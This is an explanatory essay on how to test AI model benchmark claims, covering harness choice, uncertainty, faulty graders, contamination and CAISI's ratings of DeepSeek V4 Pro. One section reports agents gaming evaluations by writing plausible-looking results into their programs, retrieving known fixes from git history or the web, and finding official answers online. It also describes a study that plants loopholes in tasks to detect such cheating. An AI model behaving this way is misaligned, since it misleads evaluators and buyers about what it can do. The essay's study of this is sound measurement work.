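*Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists five versions released between May 2025 and August 2026. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis reproduces, gives a score of 88.3% on version 2.1. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the same model scored 13% on version 4.0 when Artificial Analysis tested it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the newer tasks are much harder, but a launch post that mentioned only "Terminal-Bench" could be referring to either version.

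Since version 4.0, testers can tell from Terminal-Bench's version number whether old results still count. According to the release notes, a change in the first digit means the tasks or the environment changed, so testers must run the agents again. A change in the second digit means they only need to regrade the old work, and a change in the third means old scores still hold. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers, so a tester who saved the agents' finished work from 4.0 can regrade it without running the agents again.

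Testers should also state how many tasks they ran. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 334 tasks scores 70% out of 477 but 67% out of 500.

### How much the harness matters

The largest controlled study of harnesses is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they ran the same models in a harness built for that benchmark and in a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the general-purpose one cost less in 20 of 24.

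HAL's most striking cost comparison is less informative because both the model and the harness changed. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one harness with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for scores two points apart. The nine-fold cost difference therefore can't be attributed to the harness alone.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports an even larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Switching the same OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in either harness but ran out of time in Terminus 2.

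*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by contrast, found no detectable difference between three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks twice in each. It solved 353 and 354 in Claude Code, 355 and 348 in mini-SWE-agent, and 352 and 355 in OpenCode. Changing the harness flipped the result on about 5% of tasks, roughly as many as repeating the run in the same harness. On 150 hard data-analysis questions, each flipped about one result in six.

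These findings are consistent if a harness matters mainly when it suits the task badly or wastes a tight budget. Several mature harnesses may then give similar scores when they have enough time, but a poorly matched one can still hide a model's ability. Kapoor declared HAL's CORE-Bench benchmark "solved" in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, according to HAL's news page, *Insights*. HAL had published its own result for that model the week before.

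Public leaderboards can exaggerate how much the harness affects a model's score. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that scores for the same model on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard differed between harnesses by much more than the usual standard errors. But teams choose which results to submit, and some may have tuned a harness for the benchmark.

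A tester checking a developer's published score should use the developer's harness and settings, but a neutral harness is usually better for comparing models. Terminal-Bench (2025) built its first neutral harness, Terminus, because commercial agents often stop to ask the user for approval and some work with only one company's models. Running both kinds of harness, if the budget allows, also shows whether a score depends on the developer's software. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot reports 67.5% for Kimi K3 in its own Kimi Code harness and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, so that score does not seem to depend on Kimi Code.

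### Time, hardware and reasoning effort

The agent's virtual machine can also affect the score. If it has too little memory, a correct program may crash, and if it is slow, the agent may run out of time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the machines with the most and least resources. Anthropic sells models that compete on this benchmark, but this finding doesn't favour any of them, and the Terminal-Bench team adopted the method. For version 4.0, the team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours.

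Short time limits also penalise a model that runs on a slow or busy server, because the agent completes fewer steps before time runs out. A tester who runs the weights on rented chips should therefore check how many attempts timed out before attributing a low score to the model.

Limits on output length can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its Terminal-Bench 4.0 run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the maximum length of a single output. The Terminal-Bench team had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 tokens per output, and says it might have helped. Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% and Opus 5 scored 53.9%. The setting may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

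Higher reasoning effort does not reliably improve accuracy. In HAL, it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is only weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, because about half the comparisons would come out that way by chance if effort made no difference. The comparisons were also limited, since the "high" setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning and all nine main models date from 2025 or earlier. These results are a reason to record the effort level and test more than one, but not to choose the lowest. A full report on Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore give a score for each of its three effort levels.

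### Repeated attempts and uncertainty

Suppose a model solves 65 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the work that matters to the tester, the 95% interval is:

**65% ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 65% ± 9 points**

The model's success rate on that kind of work could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points either way.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and some from luck, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. More attempts reduce only the part that comes from luck:

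**Variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / k) / n**

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each. If a model solves a task with probability p, the variance within that task is p(1 − p). The variance between tasks measures how much p differs from one task to another.

A tester can estimate how much luck affects the results by running the benchmark twice. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The average variance within tasks is therefore half the share of tasks whose result changes between runs. In the data-analysis test above, about 16% changed. If the same were true of the 100 tasks in this example, five attempts at each would reduce the margin of error only from 9.3 points to 7.9. Unlimited attempts would reduce it to 7.5,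 and any further reduction would require more tasks.

Repetition helps much more when the tester wants to check a developer's score on the same 100 tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no error to the comparison and only random variation between attempts matters. Five attempts at each task reduce the margin of error around the tester's score from 5.5 points to 2.5. The comparison must also allow for the error in the developer's score.

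In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems with three models and two harnesses. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run they picked. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

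The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard uses five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% ± 3.1 on version 4.0, and Snorkel AI explains that this margin reflects variation between runs. It therefore shows how much the score might change if Opus 5.5 repeated the same tasks. The margin for the model's general ability at terminal work would be roughly three times as wide, because 66 tasks is a small sample. A full leaderboard run of GLM-5.3 cost about $2,700, so repeating runs is expensive.

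### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare them task by task. Both will solve many of the easy tasks and fail many of the hard ones, so only the tasks with different results help to separate them. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 55 | 12 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 28 |

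Model A scores 67% and model B scores 60% on the same tasks. The margin of error on the 7-point difference is 8 points when the tester compares the models task by task, because this paired comparison leaves out the variation that both models share. The margin would be 13 points if the tester treated the scores as results from two separate sets of tasks.

McNemar's test uses only the 17 tasks on which the models' results differed. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would happen about 14% of the time. That is too often to conclude that A is better. A split of 13 to 4 would be just significant at the usual 5% level.

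Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also ran a small open-weight Qwen model on 50 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, where the model solved 19 in one harness and 20 in each of the other two. McNemar's test found no sign of a difference, but between 10% and 26% of tasks changed outcome between harnesses, which puts the margin of error at 9 to 14 points. The test could easily have missed a difference of several points. The spreadsheet test is much stronger evidence, because with 400 tasks and about 5% changing outcome, its margin of error for a single pair of runs is around 2 points.

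### Any success or every success

Developers also summarise repeated attempts in two ways that look almost the same on the page. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability p:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**pass^k = p^k**

The average score alone doesn't determine pass@5 or pass^5. A model that always solves the same 65 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 65% on both. A model with a 65% chance of solving each task on any attempt also averages 65%, but its pass@5 is 99.5% and its pass^5 is 12%.

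A tester who has made five attempts at a task can estimate pass@k and pass^k for smaller k by counting combinations. If three of the five attempts succeeded, nine of the ten possible pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Three of the pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%.

Pass@k suits work where a good result is easy to recognise, such as code with thorough tests. Pass^k is better for work where each failure does damage, such as handling customers' refunds. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's average from single attempts is misleading, so a tester should recalculate both on the same basis.

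### When graders reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report from an open-source project. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests used to grade its repair. Some of these tests should fail before the repair and pass after it, and others check that the repair has not broken anything else.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

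The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task did not specify. One problem was based on a fix for three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the agent is given a description of only one.

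The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It represents 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, although the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may have faults too. An agent that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. Higher scores could partly reflect contamination, which OpenAI found in every leading model it tested.

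OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its models, so other researchers should check these audits. The problems are public, so anyone can open the test file and see that it imports `get_annotation`.

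Terminal-Bench 2.0 had similar faults. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks and corrected them in version 2.1. A fuller account, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), classifies them:

- In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the grader did not match. One grader required the agent to leave a database file exactly as it was, byte for byte, but the instructions never mentioned this.
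- In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page.
- In 29%, the limits on time or computing were too tight.

Some tasks had more than one fault. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). A flawed benchmark may still separate strong agents from weak ones, even if it poorly estimates how many tasks each can do, though agents with similar scores can change places.

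Before a full run, a tester can check the grader by submitting the benchmark's reference solutions, which should all pass, and empty submissions, which should all fail. These checks won't catch tests that accept only the reference solution, so someone has to read the failures to find them.

### When agents get credit without doing the work

A grader can also pass an agent that has not solved the problem. On two of HAL's benchmarks, agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the intended task.

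It is hard to measure how often agents cheat on a benchmark, because someone has to decide whether each solution is honest. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni compares how often different models use the loopholes and tests whether warnings in the prompt make them do so less, including warnings that do not describe the particular loophole.

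In other cases the agent can look up the answer, because a benchmark built from real bug reports may leave the fix in the project's git history (the record of its changes) or on the web. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, used an AI agent to review transcripts from SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing agent classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes as retrieving the fix rather than working it out. After Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

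Cursor competes with Anthropic, which makes Opus, but it reported a larger drop for its own model than for Opus. Opus retrieved the answer in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It probably solved most of those tasks without help once it could no longer retrieve the answers. Some of the drop may come from losing access to ordinary documentation, which a programmer would be free to read.

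A tester should remove later changes from the git history, block websites that hold the answers, and keep access to whatever the task needs. Running a sample of tasks with and without these restrictions shows how much the score depended on the removed changes and blocked websites.

### Reading the transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that searches transcripts with a language model, on 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent working on a web-research benchmark called AssistantBench found the official answers online. In another benchmark, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that does this scores zero, the same as one that stops and admits it can't finish, although the wrong charge is worse for a customer.

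Other faults were in the setup. In about 40% of failed attempts, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, although the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents had to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but under the harness's instructions, they had to return an explanation and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness's instructions, and the grader counted their explanations as wrong answers. One harness in the official files of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test questions among its examples. HAL's team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

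If there are only a few hundred attempts, one person can read every success on the hardest tasks and a random sample of the other attempts. The tester should sort the failures by cause: the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. Any rule for excluding an attempt must apply to successes as well as failures, and to every model in the comparison. A tester who reruns only a favourite model's failures will raise its score even if the original attempts were valid. It's best to publish the score with and without the exclusions.

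### The Kimi K3.1 Pro re-test

Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so one attempt at each could not give either percentage. Three attempts at each could, with 130 successes out of 198 for Moonshot and 133 for Artificial Analysis. If both ran three attempts per task, their results differ by only three successes.

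An outside tester got the same result from the service Moonshot was selling, which is good evidence that Moonshot did not inflate the score. But this doesn't rule out contamination, and because the first re-test used the API, the weights still need to be tested separately.

The agreement gives little evidence about whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than its rivals. Moonshot's table puts it 0.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Artificial Analysis ranks it first, 2 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. With 66 tasks, neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference. Franzen also points out that Moonshot's table is not a controlled comparison, because it combines Moonshot's own tests with scores obtained elsewhere under different conditions. It's safest to treat the leading models as equal on this benchmark.

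The improvement over Kimi K3 is another matter. A rise from 13% to 67% is far too large to be luck. But other benchmarks show much smaller gains:

| Benchmark | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 13% | 67% | 54 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 95% | 37 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 73% | 15 |
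| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | Moonshot | 56% | 61% | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Artificial Analysis | 47% | 52% | 5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 61% | 2 |

Long tasks magnify small improvements, which may be part of the explanation. If a task has 50 steps and every one has to go right, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes 13% of tasks. At 99.2% per step, it finishes 67%. Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro much more heavily on agent work, and some of that work may have resembled Terminal-Bench.

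Kimi K3's 13% could also be too low. In August, Kimi K3 scored 7.1% and GLM-5.3 scored 8.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of 70 research tasks written by scientists. Both ran in Claude Code. In the same harness, GLM-5.3 scored 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far above Kimi K3's 13%. The benchmarks cover different work, so the gap between the models may differ, but one this large is a reason to check whether something went wrong in the Kimi K3 run. Anyone who can run Kimi K3's weights could settle this by repeating the run in Claude Code with the leaderboard's settings.

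Terminal-Bench-Science is also where K3.1 Pro looks weakest. In Moonshot's own table, it scores 38.1%, against 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. With 70 tasks, the margin of error on these differences is about 16 points even without pairing, so gaps of 25 and 30 points are very unlikely to be chance. The closed models' scores match those Snorkel AI lists, so Moonshot probably took them from the public leaderboard, and a difference in setup could explain some of the gap. But a developer has little reason to understate its own model's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points in the same table. Moonshot's statement that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" is fair for general terminal work but wrong for this kind of scientific work.

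### Internal benchmarks and single demonstrations

Outsiders can't re-run Kimi Code Bench, so its scores are best treated as unverified claims. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the long-horizon part and Kimi K3 scored 55.95%. With one attempt per task and no pairing of results by task, the benchmark would need about 670 tasks for this 5.25-point gain to exceed the margin of error. Repeating attempts and comparing the two models task by task would reduce that number. A tester should ask Moonshot for the task count, the number of attempts, the harness and a few sample tasks with transcripts.

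The next step is to re-run a public benchmark that needs the same skills. SWE-Marathon, which tests long coding jobs, is an obvious choice because Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 on it, 51.7% to 46.3%. If K3.1 Pro's lead disappears in a controlled test, a buyer should give its results on Moonshot's private tasks little weight.

Moonshot's launch post also describes one very long project, in which K3.1 Pro built a walking simulator from an open-source model of the human skeleton and muscles. Over 167 missions and 420 reviews, the model improved the controller until the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once. This is impressive and shows that the model can sometimes sustain a long project, but not how often it can do so.

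Even if Moonshot tried this only once, its one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If it tried many projects and published the best, the demonstration is even weaker evidence. A reader would also need to know how much people helped, who or what did the reviews, and what the project cost.

Because the anatomical model is public, an outsider can turn the demonstration into a test. The tester would write one set of instructions, fix the harness and budget, and define success in advance, for example as ten seconds of walking with alternating steps. K3.1 Pro would then make ten attempts without human help. If all ten failed, the tester could be 95% confident that the success rate in that setup was below 26%. If seven succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would be about 35% to 93%, which is wide but still much more useful to a buyer than one video.

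## Testing on tasks the developer could not prepare for

Artificial Analysis re-tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and confirmed Moonshot's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, but a reproducible score can still overstate what a model can do. To find out whether the model performs as well on new work, a tester needs tasks the developer could not have prepared for.

### How a reproducible score can mislead

Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which includes public benchmarks and discussions of them. The most direct test is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks nobody has published. Tasks written after the weights are released work just as well, because the released weights don't change.

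A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove contamination, since the new tasks may simply be harder. The tester should also run a second model of similar ability from another developer, and compare how far each one falls:

**Excess drop = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)**

If model A falls from 80% to 50% and model B from 78% to 65%, A's excess drop is 17 points. An excess near zero doesn't rule out leakage, because both models may have trained on the same leaked tasks.

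Unpublished tasks also make it hard for an agent to look up answers during the test. When CAISI read transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 security puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three cases and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one.

A developer can also train for a benchmark without using any of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from 12 popular projects, so a developer could train on thousands of other bug reports from the same projects, in the same format and harness. The model would become better at those repairs, but its score would overstate how well it repairs other software. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the skill the same and changing everything else, such as the project, the programming language, the harness and the form of the instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weak result on Terminal-Bench-Science would fit this explanation,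 though the science tasks also need knowledge that ordinary terminal work doesn't.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone moves the difference between their scores on each by about 3 points. A developer that reports only the ten results most favourable to its model will show an average lead of a little over 2 points. The effect is larger when a model's abilities are uneven, because a model strong at maths and weak at agent work looks excellent on a list that is mostly maths. The remedy is to choose the benchmarks before running any and then report every result. Readers can also compare a launch post with the developer's previous one and ask why any benchmarks were dropped.

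### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, used several of these methods. The agency tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to the whole suite in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks based on the results.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out. CAISI built PortBench, in which an agent receives a command-line tool written in one programming language and rewrites it in another. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which is unpublished but may have reached a few outside parties.

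For the agent tasks, every model ran in the same simple harness, the ReAct agent that comes with an open-source evaluation program called Inspect. The token budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 security puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights:

**Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input**

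An agent might write 200,000 tokens, read 300,000 tokens of new material and resend its history until the total input reaches 10 million. It would use 469,000 weighted tokens, just under the SWE-bench limit. Without the weighting, resent history would use up nearly all of an agent's budget.

These are the results for V4 Pro and three closed models:

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
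|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting tools) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
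| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| CAISI's overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two-month and eight-month estimates seem to differ mostly because each side counted different benchmarks. In CAISI's own runs, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the six public tests of science, maths and bug fixing, and trailed by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond and 5 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other three tests, it trailed by 14 to 17 points. Secrecy can't fully explain those larger gaps, because one of the three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public. V4 Pro may be worse at that kind of work.

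### What PortBench adds to SWE-bench

V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, 7 points behind GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench it scored 44%, 34 points behind GPT-5.5's 78%. The standard errors that CAISI published in July imply margins of error of about 7 points on the first gap and 12 on the second, so the difference between the gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench, but that drop alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on SWE-bench. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, fell 32 points, from 73% to 41%, so V4 Pro's excess drop is −2 points. Both models may be contaminated, and the errors on PortBench are large enough to hide an excess of ten points or so, but these scores are not evidence that V4 Pro is more contaminated than a closed model of similar ability.

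A better explanation is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models well. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of its problems. If models could solve only the other 84%, GPT-5.5 would have failed 3% of the sound problems and V4 Pro 12%, about four times as many. This correction is rough, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 90% in CAISI's tests, more than the assumed maximum of 84%. It may have recognised some of the faulty problems or guessed what their tests required. PortBench scores are not bunched near the maximum, so the benchmark is informative even if nobody has cheated.

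### Turning scores into one rating

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a method developed in educational testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

The method works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The one-parameter version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds is the difference between them:

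**ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ**

Solving for p gives the logistic function:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. If two models A and B attempt the same task, subtracting one equation from the other removes the difficulty:

**odds of A / odds of B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)**

The ratio depends only on the two abilities, so it should be the same on every task. This allows comparisons between models that were run on different tests, as long as enough other models were run on overlapping sets of tests. The fit is a computer search for the abilities and difficulties that make the actual results most likely. CAISI's fit for the V4 Pro evaluation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

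CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

**odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)**

V4 Pro is rated 800 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1260. The 460-point gap gives an odds ratio of about 14 to 1. CAISI's page on V4 Pro uses a rounded rule, in which every 200 points triples the odds, which gives about 12 to 1. Each rating has a margin of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 11 to 1 and 18 to 1.

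At 14 to 1, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and 61% of those that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. But the ratio applies to single tasks, not to a benchmark's average. If V4 Pro had odds of 10 to 1 on half of a benchmark's tasks and 1 to 10 on the rest, it would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 79%. The ratio calculated from those averages is less than 4 to 1, even though it is 14 to 1 on every task. The real PortBench scores have a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, so they are compatible with the rating.

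### One ability or several

The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. If that were true, a higher-rated model would have a better chance of success on every task in every domain.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that language models, unlike people, all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, so one general ability may outweigh the rest. The paper tests this idea on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so it only weakly supports a rating that mixes exam questions with hours of agent work. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

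CAISI's results also include clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but loses on PortBench, 61% to 78%. Both differences are too large to plausibly be luck, and no single rating can reflect both. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 89.3% against 89.8%, but scored only 40% against 73.5% on Cybench. Distillation is one possible cause of such uneven ability.

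When abilities are uneven, the weights affect the overall rating. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine tests V4 Pro took, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, and PortBench makes up half of another. These are the three tests on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 most, and together they carry half the total weight. Weighting all nine tests equally would have reduced their share to a third and probably narrowed V4 Pro's overall lag. V4 Pro's security score also depends partly on the fitted model, which CAISI used to estimate the result for all 285 puzzles after running only some of them.

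One solution is to rate each ability separately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Tests meant to measure the same ability should give similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should agree less closely. These checks can help a tester decide how many ratings to use. A buyer who only needs bug fixing can skip the overall rating and look at the tests closest to that work.

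### Can anyone check a private test?

Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination but also stops outsiders from checking it. Neither DeepSeek nor a buyer can inspect PortBench. If some of its hidden tests reject correct programs, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, outsiders have no way to find out. They have to trust that CAISI wrote clear tasks, graded them properly and reported every run.

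The US government also has an interest in the outcome. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China. According to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established CAISI under its current remit in June 2025, and President Trump gave it further work through America's AI Action Plan. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models that year, NIST (2025) announced that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. An agency in this position could report accurate scores and still favour tests on which Chinese models do badly.

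CAISI's advance commitment rules out dropping a benchmark because V4 Pro did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen domains and weights that it expected to suit American models. A dated public list of the benchmarks and weights would let outsiders confirm that CAISI chose them in advance. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's shows only tests on which V4 Pro lags, although the overall rating uses the full suite.

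Other facts support the evaluation. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, and anyone with the hardware can rerun them on the same weights. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 39 points on one of those seven, CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 34 on PortBench. CAISI also published results that don't favour American companies, including V4 Pro's high maths scores and its lower costs on most tests.

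An evaluator could make its results easier to check without revealing the tasks. It could publish a hash of the test files before a model comes out and release the files when it retires the test, so that anyone could confirm the files had not changed. It could also let a second institution run the test under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each model's result on each numbered task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing such results because they can reveal faulty tasks and scores that reflect formatting or contamination instead of ability. Outsiders could also refit CAISI's ratings with their own weights.

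Private tests also become less reliable with reuse, because the risk that their questions leak grows with each round of testing. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so DeepSeek never receives the questions. But CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which do receive them. Contracts may forbid the companies to train on the questions, but the risk of leaks is still higher for these closed models.

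### Building a held-out test

A buyer who writes a small held-out test does not have to trust the developer's results. PortBench's design is worth copying because the original program supplies the correct outputs. The buyer picks small tools that their organisation wrote for its own use and never published, and tells the agent to rewrite each one in another language. A script then runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The agent must not see these inputs beforehand, or it may write a program that handles only those cases.

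The tester should fix the tasks, settings and list of models before the first run, and include an older model whose ability is already well known. If all the models score near zero, or all score near 100%, the test can't distinguish between them. Thirty tasks with one attempt each are enough to detect a gap as large as the one on PortBench, but reliably detecting a 7-point gap would take about 270 tasks.

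Open-weight models should run on the buyer's own machines so that the tasks stay private for testing the next release. It's safest to run closed models last and assume the tasks may no longer be secret afterwards.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI used much the same approach for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

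Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding at similar token use. The PortBench results don't support this claim. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points.

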